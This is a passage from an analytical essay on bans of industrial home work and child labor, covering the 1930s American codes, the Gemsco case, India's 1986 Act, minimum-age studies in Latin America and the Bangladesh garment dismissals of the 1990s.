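Even full enforcement of equal hourly pay would leave employers some reason to use home workers. Brown described trades with short, unpredictable seasons, in which a manufacturer could take on home workers for a rush and drop them afterward without paying for idle factory space. In a Pennsylvania survey of about 600 employers, roughly 15 percent gave space, rent or other overhead as their main reason for sending work out.

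The ILO's Home Work Convention of 1996 commits governments that ratify it to promote, as far as possible, equal treatment of home workers and other wage earners in matters including pay, safety, social security and minimum age. The Convention sets no pay rate and leaves inspection to each country. Only about a dozen countries have ratified it, so it offers little evidence on whether equal pay can work where the American codes failed.

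### The American bans of 1933 to 1935

In 1934, Skinner counted 107 industry codes that dealt with home work, 90 of which provided for its complete abolition. Because the codes covered whole industries, a firm could no longer escape a ban by sending work to another state. Many manufacturers supported the bans because a firm that paid the new factory minimum wage could not compete with one that paid home workers a fraction of it.

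The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935, before the two bureaus could begin a planned study of the bans. They carried out the study that summer, and *Prohibition of Industrial Home Work in Selected Industries* (Skinner 1938) reported the results. Investigators interviewed 117 firms and 505 families in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. They chose five industries in which home work had been important, and firms for which the ban had posed a real problem. Twenty-one of the firms were contractors who had no workshop and only distributed work to homes. The bans had been in force for 5 to 17 months.

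Ninety-three of the firms had brought at least some of their home workers into a factory. Three had moved the work inside without hiring anyone, and four had passed it to contractors who opened shops. The other 17 had dropped the product, moved it to a factory abroad, gone out of business, obtained exemptions for all their home workers, or kept sending work out.

| Industry | Firms reporting | Home workers before the ban | Factory workers on the same operations afterward | Share | Main explanation |
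|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 48 | 2,301 | 2,153 | 94% | Strong union, good compliance |
| Men's neckwear | 21 | 834 | 435 | 52% | Exemption certificates, violations |
| Tags | 6 | 518 | 248 | 48% | Machines replaced hand stringing |
| Artificial flowers | 18 | 471 | 168 | 36% | Certificates, violations |
| Jewelry | 15 | 1,228 | 90 | 7% | Collapse in demand |
| All five | 108 | 5,352 | 3,094 | 58% | |

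The 58 percent is the number of people doing the work after the ban as a share of the number before it. It is not the share of home workers who kept their jobs, because they were not always the same people. Of the 93 firms that brought workers inside, 63 recruited all of them from their own former home workers, and 30 recruited only half that way. The missing 42 percent cannot be used as an estimate of leakage either, because jewelry accounts for half of it. Without jewelry, the 58 percent rises to 73 percent.

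### Why the industries differed

Jewelry firms had sent only their cheapest goods into homes. Five of the fifteen firms, with a total of about 500 home workers, lost that business to a change in women's fashions and to Japanese imports, and would have had little work to give out even without a ban. Another manufacturer had employed about 500 people to restring bead necklaces that had gone out of style. He closed when the ban came in, and admitted that only the low wages of home work had kept him in business. The ban at least partly caused his workers' losses, though the business may not have lasted long anyway.

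Tag manufacturers mechanized much of the work. Before the ban, home workers had strung nearly all of the more than 150 varieties of tag. Afterward, machines strung the standard ones and factory workers strung the rest. Men's clothing firms also bought machines, for buttonholes and the simpler seams, and divided the remaining hand sewing into steps that beginners could learn, but they still needed nearly as many people as before. Skinner gave much of the credit to the clothing union, which helped enforce the ban, and investigators heard almost no complaints of violations in men's clothing.

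The neckwear and artificial flower industries had no comparable enforcement, and some of their home work continued under exemption certificates. In May 1934 President Roosevelt had exempted three groups from the bans: people whose physical disability kept them out of factories, people who had earned their living at home and were too old to adjust to factory work, and people who had to stay home to care for an invalid. Each worker needed a certificate from a state labor department or similar agency, and was supposed to be paid factory rates and work no more than factory hours.

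According to a member of the body that administered the flower code, employers urged certificate holders to accept more work than they could do themselves and pass the rest to neighbors and friends. An inspector who visited the holder would find a lawful home worker. One neckwear firm, which had used 40 home workers before the ban, took 6 into its factory and held certificates for 30 more. The neckwear industry employed only 2 percent of Pennsylvania's home workers in September 1933, but it later accounted for more than 30 percent of those with certificates.

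Others did not bother with certificates. One flower manufacturer gave his factory employees work for their friends and relatives to do. The employees picked it up several blocks from the factory in the evening and left the finished flowers in parcel lockers at subway stations for the firm to collect.

Some flower firms also undermined the move from homes to factories by keeping the old piece rates. A woman working alone in a factory could not earn a decent wage at a rate based on her children helping. Her neighbors, working illegally at home with the whole family, sometimes earned more than she did. Flower manufacturers then complained that former home workers were slow and kept quitting. Employers in the other four industries made few such complaints, and most of their new factory hands were keeping pace with the other workers within a month.

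### What happened to the families

Employers' lists greatly understated how many people did home work. The 505 families each had one name on a payroll, but 1,211 of their members had done the work. About one in six of those whose ages the investigators learned, or 187 people, were under sixteen. The factories hired 277 people from these families. The ban was meant to cause part of the drop from 1,211 to 277, since a factory could not employ a ten-year-old alongside her mother.

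Those who got factory jobs generally did well. The median home worker had earned 14 cents an hour, while the median factory worker on the same operations earned 44. The codes had also raised factory wages, so the ban does not explain the whole difference. In 80 percent of the families where someone moved into a factory, that person alone earned more than the entire family had earned at home. Most said they preferred the factory, many because it got the "everlasting clutter" of work out of the house.

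Critics of prohibition worried about the people who could not make this move. Brown cited a New York survey of 670 home workers in which 56 percent gave child care as a reason for working at home, and 20 percent gave disability or old age. The exemption order covered old age, disability and care of an invalid, but not care of a healthy child, so it left out the largest group.

Skinner argued that such worries were exaggerated. In 241 of the 505 families someone had gone to work in a factory, and most of the mothers who did so had arranged child care without much trouble. In just 73 families, or 14 percent, the person interviewed said that nobody could take a job outside the home. Only 18 families had applied for public relief because they had lost their home work.

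These figures are less reassuring than Skinner suggested. In another 156 families, somebody was free to take a job but had not found one. Together with the 73, that makes 229 families, or 45 percent, with no outside job to replace the home work. A lack of jobs left a family without that replacement just as a lack of child care did. This was during the Depression, so a ban in better times would probably have cost fewer families their income. The preference for factory work also comes only from people who had been offered it.

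The result in men's clothing is the most useful for a drafter. It suggests that an industry can move nearly all its home work onto employers' premises in under a year and a half if the product still sells and someone monitors the employers. It doesn't show that the families avoid losing income, which was a problem again when football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, moved stitching out of homes in the 1990s.

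### *Gemsco* and the wage floor

When the codes ended in 1935, home work increased sharply. Congress passed a national minimum wage in 1938. The official who administered it first tried to regulate home work, then banned it between 1941 and 1943 in seven industries: knitted outerwear, women's apparel, jewelry, gloves and mittens, buttons and buckles, handkerchiefs, and embroideries. The exemptions were much like those of 1934. Embroidery firms challenged their ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Gemsco, Inc. v. Walling*.

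The industry had 8,500 to 12,000 home workers at its peak, alongside 18,500 factory workers. Its minimum wage had been 37½ cents an hour since January 1941, and officials found that 61.2 percent of home workers earned less than that over the next year and a half. Nearly 30 percent earned less than 25 cents. The share of home workers paid below the minimum ranged by type of work from 23 percent in crochet beading to 90 percent in lace cutting.

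Rutledge concluded that without the ban on home work "the floor for the entire industry falls", for factory workers as well. Suppose a piece of embroidery takes an hour. A firm that obeys the law pays the new minimum of 40 cents for it, while a competitor pays a home worker 25 cents and can sell for less. The first firm must then lose orders, send work out to homes itself or underpay its factory workers. Inspectors could prevent this only by finding and timing thousands of people in their homes, which they had tried and failed to do.

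The argument is plausible, but the case did not test it. The embroidery firms conceded that the official could not enforce the minimum without a ban, and disputed only whether Congress had authorized him to impose one. The Court therefore had to accept his findings as fact.

Some of the supporting evidence was also selective. To show that home workers could move into factories, Rutledge cited a Children's Bureau investigation of 75 firms, in which 2,588 factory workers had taken over from 3,135 home workers, or about 83 percent. Those numbers exactly match the figures for men's clothing and neckwear firms in the 1935 survey. They leave out tags, flowers and jewelry, the three industries with the lowest percentages. With all five industries included, the figure would have been 58 percent.

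Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the ban forced about 40 percent of the industry's workers to stop working at home or leave the trade. He asked whether the official could shut down an entire industry if its wages were found impossible to police. He also noted that earlier drafts of the law had expressly allowed bans on home work, and that Congress had removed those words. The majority replied that the words were only an example of a general power, which remained in the law.

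Experience in other industries also weakens the claim that legal home work destroys a minimum wage. Under the 1938 law, the federal government restricted home work only in these seven industries, and the minimum wage survived elsewhere. The claim is strongest in industries such as embroidery, where home workers do a large share of the work and compete directly with factory workers, and much weaker in industries with only a handful of home workers.

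### From bans to certificates

The seven bans lasted almost unchanged for forty years. The Labor Department began to review them in 1980 and heard from home workers who liked their jobs and did not feel exploited. In May 1981 it proposed to lift all seven, and received comments from more than 10,000 people and organizations. That October it lifted only the ban on knitted outerwear. The garment workers' union and other groups sued, and in 1983 a federal appeals court restored the ban because the department had not adequately explained its decision.

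The department tried again with a compromise, set out in the Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1984). A knitwear firm could employ home workers if it first obtained a certificate, which required only its name and address. A firm without a certificate remained under the ban. If investigators caught it using home workers, the department could refuse it a certificate for up to a year and ask a court to stop shipments of the goods.

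The department's best argument was that a flat ban discourages complaints. A home worker who reports underpayment will probably lose her job, because the job itself is illegal. Her employer is already breaking the law by giving her work, and so gains little by paying her properly. A ban also gives inspectors no list of the firms that use home workers. These problems would apply to any ban that depends on reports from people who benefit from the banned arrangement.

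Certificates solve only part of this, because a firm that intends to pay less than the minimum has good reason not to apply, and investigators still have to find it. The department pointed to 591 investigations of employers of home workers between October 1981 and the end of 1983, compared with about 75 to 80 in the previous six years, but this count doesn't measure how many home workers received the minimum wage. The department also argued that it could police the knitwear industry because it had only about 63,000 production workers, which does not support lifting bans in larger trades.

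In November 1988 the department extended employer certificates to most of the other restricted industries, but kept the bans on making women's apparel at home and on hazardous jewelry work. *Homeworker Employer Certificates*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, now requires a firm to give assurances that it obeys the wage law and will have money for any back pay it comes to owe. Investigators are supposed to visit soon after the firm receives its certificate, and to return if they find violations.

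*Employment of Homeworkers in Certain Industries*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force in June 2026. It lets a knitwear firm with a certificate hire anyone to work at home, but a woman who wants to sew dresses at home for a manufacturer generally needs her own certificate. She can get one if she is too old or disabled for factory work or has an invalid to care for, but not because she has young children.

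## Testing whether a child labor ban reduced child labor

After the American codes banned home work, investigators could visit the firms and ask where the work had gone. That seldom works for child labor, because few employers keep accurate records of the children they employ. Economists instead use household surveys to compare children covered by a law with similar children who aren't.

Testing a ban requires a comparison because child labor rises and falls for many reasons. The ILO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that 152 million children were in child labor in 2016, 160 million in 2020 and 138 million in 2024. If a country passed a ban in 2020, child labor there could easily have fallen by 2024 even without the ban. In the best-known test of a ban in a poor country, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) concluded that India's 1986 child labor act made children under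 fourteen more likely to work, relative to older children.

### The reach of India's 1986 Act

Earlier Indian statutes had set different minimum ages for different trades, such as 12 on plantations and 15 in motor transport. The 1986 Act set a single minimum age of 14 for every trade on its list. By the early 1990s the list included mines, foundries, ports, looms, construction and car repair, as well as the making of beedis, matches, explosives, soap and garments. Children could work in trades not on the list, but they had to have an hour's rest after three hours of work and could not work overtime or between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m.

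The Act also excluded most of agriculture. Together with the exemption for family workshops, this left most working children uncovered. In the 2015 version of their study, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that only 8 to 10 percent of working children had jobs that the Act banned, and that most worked for their own households.

Employers who broke the law ran little risk. State inspectors found 5,060 violations from 1990 to 1993, and 772 of them (15 percent) led to convictions, according to figures that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. If courts imposed the minimum fine of 10,000 rupees for each conviction, employers paid an average of about 1,500 rupees per violation found. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false age certificate cost 100 rupees.

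### How a ban could put more children to work

The economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van published a model of child labor in 1998, and Basu adapted it in 2005 to laws that governments enforce weakly. Both versions rest on two premises:

1. Employers can replace adults with children at a fixed rate. If a child does half as much as an adult, two children are as useful as one adult.
2. Parents send children to work only if the adults, who already work as much as they can, earn too little for the family to subsist. They then send only as many children as it takes to reach subsistence.

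In the 2005 version, every employer of children has some chance of paying a fine. Employers pass this expected cost on to the children:

$$\text{child wage} = (\text{child's output as a share of an adult's} \times \text{adult wage}) - \text{expected fine}$$

The second premise then determines how many children a family sends to work, up to the number it has:

$$\text{children at work} = \frac{\text{subsistence income} - \text{adult earnings}}{\text{child wage}}$$

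Suppose a family's adults earn 30 less than the family needs. If each child can earn 10, three children must work. Under a ban, employers face a 1-in-40 chance of a fine of 100 for each child they employ, so they cut the child wage by the expected fine of 2.5, to 7.5. Four children must then work to earn the same 30. The table extends the example to heavier fines for a family with four children, holding adult earnings constant.

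| Expected fine per child | Child wage | Children needed to earn 30 | Children at work | Income below subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 | 30 |

Weak enforcement increases child labor in this example, and strong enforcement ends it but leaves the family far below subsistence. Under weak enforcement, the additional children compete with adults for work, so adult wages fall too and the family's shortfall grows. But if a ban removes children from the labor market, employers have to compete for adult workers. In Basu and Van's 1998 model, adult wages may then rise so much that parents no longer need their children's earnings. Basu and Van also modeled a different kind of partial enforcement, in which the law applies fully to some firms and not at all to others. Adult wages can then rise,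 and child labor can fall, even though many firms are unregulated.

The perverse result depends heavily on the second premise. Parents who are a little better off may compare a child's wage with the value of schooling, and a lower wage would give them more reason to choose school. So a ban like India's should increase child work mainly among the poorest families, and its overall effect depends on how many families are that poor.

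### When the ban covers only some trades

Basu's model has a single labor market, but the Indian Act banned child labor in workshops and did not cover most farms. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore worked out the effects of a ban when there are two sectors.

Suppose 100 children work in workshops and 100 on farms, and people can move freely between the two. If child labor is banned only in workshops, the workshop children move to the farms, which lowers farm wages. Adults then leave the farms to replace the children in the workshops, until wages return to their old level. All 200 children still work, now on farms, so the leakage ratio is 1.

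In practice, adult farm workers may lack the skills or the caste and family connections needed to get workshop jobs. Employers then can't replace all the children, so they keep some at lower pay. Families that relied on workshop wages have to send more children to work, mostly on farms, where anyone can find a job. If the number of children in workshops fell from 100 to 70 and the number on farms rose from 100 to 150, the total would rise to 220 and the ratio would be about 1.7. Child labor can even increase in both sectors.

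### Comparing children by age, siblings and state

Bharadwaj and colleagues made three comparisons using India's National Sample Survey, which asked households about their members' work before the Act, in 1983, and after it, in 1987–88 and 1993–94.

The simplest comparison was between children aged 10 to 13, whom the Act covered, and those aged 14 to 17. In the 2015 paper, the younger group's likelihood of working rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the older group's. That increase was equal to 22 percent of the share of 10- to 13-year-olds who worked in 1983.

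Child work was falling throughout this period, so the estimate implies that the Act slowed the decline, not that more Indian children worked in 1994 than in 1983. If 12 percent of younger children had worked before the Act and 9 percent afterward, an effect of 2.6 points would mean that the share would have fallen to 6.4 percent without the Act.

This comparison assumes that, without the Act, the share of children working would have fallen by the same number of percentage points in both age groups. That is doubtful because the groups started at different rates. Suppose 12 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group worked, and economic growth cut both shares by a sixth. The younger group's share would fall by 2 points and the older group's by 5, so the comparison would show a 3-point relative rise for the younger group even if the law had no effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues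 recognized the problem and called this estimate mostly suggestive. When they compared only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, whose starting rates were closer, the estimate was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Their preferred test compares children of the same age, which avoids this difficulty. Take two eleven-year-old girls, one with a brother of twelve and the other with a brother of fifteen. If the Act cuts the twelve-year-old's wage, his sister may have to go to work as well. The other girl's brother is old enough to work legally, so her family loses less. The 2015 paper found that children aged 10 to 13 became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work if they had a sibling in that age range, an increase of about 7.8 percent over the pre-ban rate. For children aged 6 to 9, the increase was 0.4 percentage points, or 25 percent of a much lower rate. The researchers found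 no effect when they repeated the test with siblings too young or too old for the Act to matter, or with a false starting date.

Finally, they compared states. The sibling effect was 1.5 points larger where the banned industries employed more households, and 1.4 points larger where inspections were more likely. Both differences fit the model, in which a ban has no effect unless employers take the fines seriously, but both were only weakly significant. The inspection records also date from 1997 to 2005, after the last survey, so ranking states by them is useful only if the states that inspected most in those years had also done so a decade earlier.

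### How much the Indian result can support

The 2.6-point estimate looks too large to be the effect of this law alone. About 12 percent of children aged 10 to 13 worked before the ban, and at most a tenth of those had jobs that it covered, or roughly 1 child in 100. Even if all of them had moved into exempt work, it would have grown by only about 1 point. Bharadwaj and colleagues replied that the Act's limits on hours also made children costlier to hire in unlisted trades. Some children who already worked occasionally may also have begun to work most of the time, which the survey would count as new employment. Both explanations are possible, but they require a lightly enforced law to have affected far more families than it directly covered, which makes the sibling estimate of 0.9 points easier to believe.

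The comparisons also differ on where the additional work took place. In the comparison by age, most of the increase was in paid work, and work in the banned jobs even rose by 0.4 points. In the comparison by sibling, work in the banned jobs didn't change, and most of the increase was in household production. The sibling result looks more like leakage into the family exemption. But household production includes both weeding the family's field and rolling beedis at home for a company, so the estimate can't show how much factory work givers-out moved into homes.

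The Indian survey also did not record how many hours children worked. It recorded each child's main activity over the year and the days worked in the past week. If 100 children who each worked 40 hours a week were replaced by 130 who each worked 20, the survey would show the 30 percent rise in the number of working children but not the 35 percent fall in their total hours.

The evidence on wages is even thinner, because 96 percent of the people aged 10 to 17 in the sample had no recorded wage. Children's wages fell by 7.8 percent relative to adults', as Basu's model predicts, but the average could also have fallen because the better-paid children stopped working. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the children's education to check for this and found no sign of it, though education is a crude measure of what a child can earn from work such as weaving.

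The estimated size of the effect also changed between versions. In a VoxEU column on the 2013 draft, the three economists put the relative rise at 1.7 points and the fall in wages at nearly 4 percent. The 2020 abstract reports effects in the same directions but gives no sizes. The 2.6 and 0.9 figures are therefore best cited as a working paper's estimates.

Their conclusion about family welfare changed more. The 2013 draft by Bharadwaj and colleagues described households as worse off in spending, calorie intake and assets. By 2015 the remaining losses were a slightly less varied diet and a fall in assets of less than one-fiftieth of a standard deviation. The abstract published in 2020 reports no economically meaningful change in assets or calories, though fewer of the younger children were in school. People who cite the study as proof that the ban impoverished families are repeating a claim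 the researchers have since dropped.

### Minimum ages elsewhere

If inspectors enforced a minimum age, paid work should jump when children reach it. Edmonds and Shrestha (2012), in *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor*, looked for that jump in surveys from 59 mostly low-income countries. They found no sign that any of these countries enforced its minimum age, although one appeared to enforce its rules on light work. A child's age explained less than 1 percent of the variation in paid employment, while characteristics shared by children in the same household explained 63 percent. A typical minimum-age law in these countries therefore seems to have done little good or harm.

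In December 1998 a Brazilian constitutional amendment raised the minimum working age from 14 to 16, effective the next day, but let children who already had jobs keep them. Children who turned 14 just before the change could therefore be legally employed, while those who turned 14 just after could not. Piza, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, compared the two groups and found that paid work fell by 35 percent among urban boys, who made up half of all paid child labor. Most of the drop was in informal jobs.

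In *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (2021), Bargain and Boutin studied the same law and found no sizeable effect overall. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they counted different children, with Bargain and Boutin including unpaid work, rural areas and girls. In a 2022 draft, Piza and colleagues pointed out that almost 80 percent of the 14-year-olds working in rural areas were unpaid, and that more than half of the urban girls with paid jobs were housekeepers in their employers' homes, where inspectors rarely went. Piza and colleagues also found no effect across all children. Bargain and Boutin did find a drop of 4 points in states with above-average inspection.

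A fall in paid work could mean that boys had moved to unpaid work for their families. In Brazil, that seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the share of urban boys who attended school and did not work rose by about a tenth. The boys were still less likely to have a paid job at 18, but the 2022 draft found no difference in their employment or wages 8 to 15 years after the ban.

Mexico is a useful test of penalties because it raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 in June 2014 without adding any punishment. A labor reform a year later introduced penalties for employers of up to four years in prison and fines of 250 to 5,000 times the minimum wage. The reform also restricted the hiring of 15- to 17-year-olds, particularly those who had not finished basic education, which made it harder to replace a 14-year-old with someone slightly older. *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and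 School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2025) compares children who were 14 when each change took effect with children born earlier in the same year, who had already turned 15.

| Change in Mexican law | Effect on share working | Effect on share in school |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: higher minimum age only | −0.4 points, not significant | +1.9 points |
| 2015: penalties and rules for older minors | −1.2 points | +2.2 points |

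Child labor fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 16 percent of the rate before the reform. Nearly all of the working children had informal jobs, so the law had some effect outside registered firms. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores credited the penalties, more inspections and publicity, but could not separate their effects. The estimates for the two years differ by 0.8 points, and their combined standard error is about 0.6, so chance could easily explain the difference.

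The average combines results for girls, who became 3.6 points less likely to work, and boys, who became 1.1 points more likely. Some families may have sent a son to work in place of a daughter. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores found no shift of work to parents or older siblings.

Early American state laws offer little evidence that a minimum working age reduces child labor on its own. According to a 2022 draft by Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, the economist Carolyn Moehling found that these laws explained only a small part of the decline in child labor between 1880 and 1930. Marco Manacorda used data from 1920 and found that the laws reduced work among younger siblings but increased it among older ones. This was at least a shift in the direction legislators wanted, since the older siblings could work legally.

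In 2014 Bolivia lowered its minimum working age in practice from 14 to 10 and gave working children protections similar to those of adults. Children of 12 and 13 could work for others if a parent and a local office approved. *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers* (Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio) found that work by children under 14 fell, especially where inspections were more likely. The decline was concentrated in the most visible kinds of work, which suggests that firms wanted to avoid attracting inspectors. In Bolivia and Brazil, the likelihood of inspection seems to have mattered more than the minimum age.

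### What to measure

One survey from before a ban is rarely enough to judge its effect. The Indian study had only one detailed survey from before 1986, so it could not show whether younger and older children's work had already been falling at different rates. Surveys should also record paid work, unpaid family work and home work for a business separately, with the hours spent on each. If a ban moves a child from a factory to her mother's workbench, researchers who count only wage earners will conclude that it succeeded, while those who count any work will conclude that it failed, even if she now works far fewer hours.

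The survey should cover everyone in the household, including children above the age limit. Otherwise a family that replaces one working child with another will appear to have stopped using child labor. The survey should also record family income and school attendance, because a child who loses a job may end up neither working nor studying. This danger drew attention when Bangladesh's garment factories dismissed children in the 1990s.

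Parents may also hide work once it becomes illegal. Piza and colleagues cite research suggesting that the true number of working children worldwide may be more than twice the official estimate because of under-reporting. If under-reporting increases after a ban, surveys can show a fall in child labor that never happened. This bias can't explain the rise measured in India, because it would have made any rise look smaller. It is a greater concern in Mexico, where the study reported a fall and one adult usually answered for the whole household.

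### Adding cash and schooling

In Basu's model, money can offset the harm that a weak ban does. The family in the example needed four working children after the wage fell to 7.5. A payment of 7.5 would reduce its shortfall to 22.5, so three working children would be enough again. A payment of 30 would remove the need for any child to work. A family that loses a child's wage to a well-enforced ban would also need the full 30.

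Cash programs have had more varied results in practice. A 2018 brief by Bharadwaj and colleagues cited a study of Ecuador in which cash transfers greatly reduced the number of children in paid work. Mexico's PROGRESA, which from 1997 paid families whose children attended school regularly, raised enrollment substantially but reduced child labor only modestly. *Labor Inspections as Law Enforcement on Child Labor in Brazil*, which compared Brazilian states, found that inspections also reduced child labor, though by less than cash transfers did. None of these studies compared a ban alone with the same ban plus cash, so the case for combining them depends on the model and on separate evidence for each policy.

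The evidence for adding compulsory schooling is more direct. Two studies of the early American laws, summarized by Piza and colleagues, found that child labor fell more where states combined a minimum working age with compulsory schooling. Edmonds also recommended coordinating the two kinds of law in *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* (2014), although he thought a minimum working age did little for education by itself.

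Schooling laws have an enforcement advantage because a school register covers children wherever they work. An official who can't enter a home can still check whether a child was at school. In Leek in the 1860s, Farrow kept track of workshop children partly through their school attendance. But a register doesn't record what children do before or after lessons, when India still allows them to help in a family business.

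## Children dismissed from export industries: Bangladesh and Sialkot

In the 1990s foreign customers forced two export industries in Bangladesh and Pakistan to stop employing children, which the countries' labor inspectors had not done. American politicians and campaigners threatened a boycott of clothes from Bangladesh and footballs from Sialkot, a manufacturing city in Pakistan. The pressure applied only to exported goods, so a child who lost a job sewing shirts could still work breaking stones for a local builder.

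### The Harkin bill and the dismissals

In 1992, US Senator Tom Harkin introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act, which would have banned imports made with child labor. The United States bought most of Bangladesh's garments. That December, the television network NBC accused Wal-Mart of buying clothes made by children there. Bangladeshi law already set a minimum age of 14 for factory work, but employers had a financial incentive to ignore it. Alam reports in *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!* that children agreed to work for 500 taka (about $12) a month, when the legal minimum for a factory helper was 930 taka.

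Harkin reintroduced the bill in amended form in 1993. Congress never passed it, but the threat led the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association to tell its members to remove workers under 14 by October 31, 1994. Factories dismissed the children with no school places or money arranged for them.

On follow-up visits, UNICEF and the ILO found former garment workers crushing stones and hustling on the streets. Alam considered these jobs more dangerous and exploitative than the ones they had lost. Some boys found work in welding shops and bicycle factories. Girls usually stayed at home to do housework, and many married to ease their families' money problems. Factory jobs had given girls some protection from such marriages. In a Dhaka University study, *Female Children In The Labour Market*, 90.9 percent of parents and guardians said garment work deterred child marriage.

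### Where the number 50,000 comes from

In most accounts, about 50,000 children lost their jobs. The number appears in the garment employers' October 1994 press release, which Alam quotes. The employers wanted to blame the bill for the children's hardship and to assure buyers that the children were gone, and a large number helped with both. A UNICEF worker confirmed to Alam that the jobs disappeared overnight, but did not confirm how many.

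Later estimates offer less support than they seem to. *Elimination of Child Labor in the Garment Industry Bangladesh* (Reja, 2017) quotes a 2004 ILO evaluation that put the number of child workers in the industry at 50,000 to 60,000 in 1993. A joint survey in late 1995 found about 10,000. Reja concluded from the difference that factories had dismissed about 51,000.

That subtraction assumes both counts were right and that factories had dismissed every child missing from the second count. But few owners admitted to the surveyors that they employed children. Age also explains part of the fall, since a twelve-year-old in 1993 was old enough to work legally by 1995. Reja cites another estimate, that only 10,000 to 30,000 children worked in registered factories before 1992 and the rest worked in unregistered workshops outside the association's control. If that is right, the association's members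 can't have dismissed 50,000.

| Date | What the number counts | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | Estimated child workers in registered factories | 10,000–30,000 |
| 1993 | Estimated child workers in the garment industry | 50,000–60,000 |
| October 1994 | Dismissals, according to the employers | 50,000 |
| August–November 1995 | Under-14s found in the joint survey | 9,546 (about 10,546 in other sources) |
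| October 1996 | Under-14s found in a second search | 5,674 |
| August 1995–December 2001 | All under-14s identified | 27,951 |
| January–September 2003 | Under-14s found by monitors | 49 |

Employers certainly dismissed children, probably many thousands of them. But the figure of 50,000 is their own estimate, and nobody seems to have counted the children as they left.

### The 1995 agreement

On July 4, 1995, the employers' association, UNICEF and the ILO signed a Memorandum of Understanding, which the government endorsed. It was meant to work as follows:

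1. The partners would survey the factories together and register every worker under 14.
2. Owners would hire nobody else under 14, and would keep the children they already had until the school program was ready.
3. UNICEF and local nonprofit groups would open special schools.
4. Each child who enrolled would receive 300 taka (about $7) a month to make up for lost wages.
5. Monitors from the ILO, the association and the government would check the factories.
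6. Factories would take the children back once they were old enough to work legally.

The timetable made the second step hard to carry out. The agreement called for all children to be out of the factories by October 31, 1995, when the survey was still under way and no school had opened. The first school opened in January 1996, and 2,200 children had enrolled by August. The US Embassy then set a new deadline of October 1996, and a search before that date found 5,674 children still at work.

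The stipend was also too small for many families. It replaced 60 percent of the 500 taka that a young helper might earn, but much less of an experienced worker's pay. Alam interviewed a thirteen-year-old machine operator who was her family's main breadwinner and earned 2,200 taka a month with overtime. The stipend would have replaced 14 percent of her pay. She had also finished grade five, the highest grade the special schools taught. A boy who did enroll still worked in a tailor's shop for more than nine hours a day.

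Children who had lost their jobs before the survey could not join, because the schools admitted only registered children. The program therefore excluded most of the children whose dismissal had prompted it.

By 2001 the partners had identified 27,951 child workers and enrolled 8,517 of them in school, or 30 percent. Two years later, 2,035 had completed skills training and 451 families had received small loans. The US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Program Implementation* (2000) credited the program with 10,546 enrollments, but that number matches the count of children found in 1995, so the auditors may have mistaken the number of children identified for the number enrolled. They also complained that the project's records did not show how long the children stayed in school, whether they worked at the same time or what happened to them afterward.

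Results inside the factories were much better. New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry* reports that the share of factories using child labor fell from 42.5 percent in 1995 to 4.5 percent in 2000. In the first nine months of 2003, monitors found 49 children in an industry that employed 1.8 million people.

### Did the pressure backfire?

The usual reading is that rich-country campaigners caused poor children to lose their jobs and end up in worse ones. Basu's model would also predict this for a family that can't subsist without a child's wage.

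But there is little evidence of what happened to most of the children. Reja quotes a 2004 evaluation by UNICEF and the ILO, which said the belief that many had turned to more hazardous work, including prostitution, came from "much speculation". Accounts of the follow-up visits differ. Alam mentions stone-crushing and street hustling, and a 2004 article by Rahman, Khanam and Absar adds prostitution. Neither says how many children the visitors traced. Most of the industry's child workers were girls, who according to Alam usually stayed at home. The visits show that some children went into worse jobs, but not that most did, and they don't provide the numerator for a leakage ratio.

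Reja judged the program a "contingent success" because it removed children from the registered factories but did little to rehabilitate them. Their removal matters more than critics of the pressure usually acknowledge. UNICEF and the ILO estimated that about 10 percent of garment workers were under 14 in 1992. Had that share held as the industry grew, its factories would have employed about 180,000 children by 2003. The share might have fallen anyway, and some of the children the factories never hired presumably worked elsewhere. Still, assessing only the children dismissed in 1993 and 1994 leaves out later children who might have gone to school instead of working in the factories.

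So the pressure probably harmed many of the children it removed and may have helped some who came after them. Its effect on child labor nationwide was small. Understanding Children's Work (2011), a research program of the ILO, UNICEF and the World Bank, estimated that 3.6 million Bangladeshi children aged 7 to 14 were working in 2006. Even if the employers' number is right, the children dismissed equaled about 1.4 percent of that number.

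### What the factory counts miss

Some children stayed in the factories without appearing in the counts. One girl told Alam that managers had hidden her under tables, in a toilet and on the roof when foreign buyers visited. Few Bangladeshis had birth certificates, so managers judged age by size. A tall thirteen-year-old could keep her job, while an older girl who was small from malnutrition might lose hers. The US Department of Labor also received allegations that factories removed children before inspections and brought them back afterward, but its auditors did not investigate.

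Factories probably didn't hide enough children to explain a fall from thousands to 49, but they were never entirely free of child labor. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, researchers writing in The Himalayan Times reported that their data still showed girls under 14 in garment work, although the government claimed there were none. They thought a 77 percent rise in the industry's minimum wage, to $68 a month, had made the jobs more attractive to young girls.

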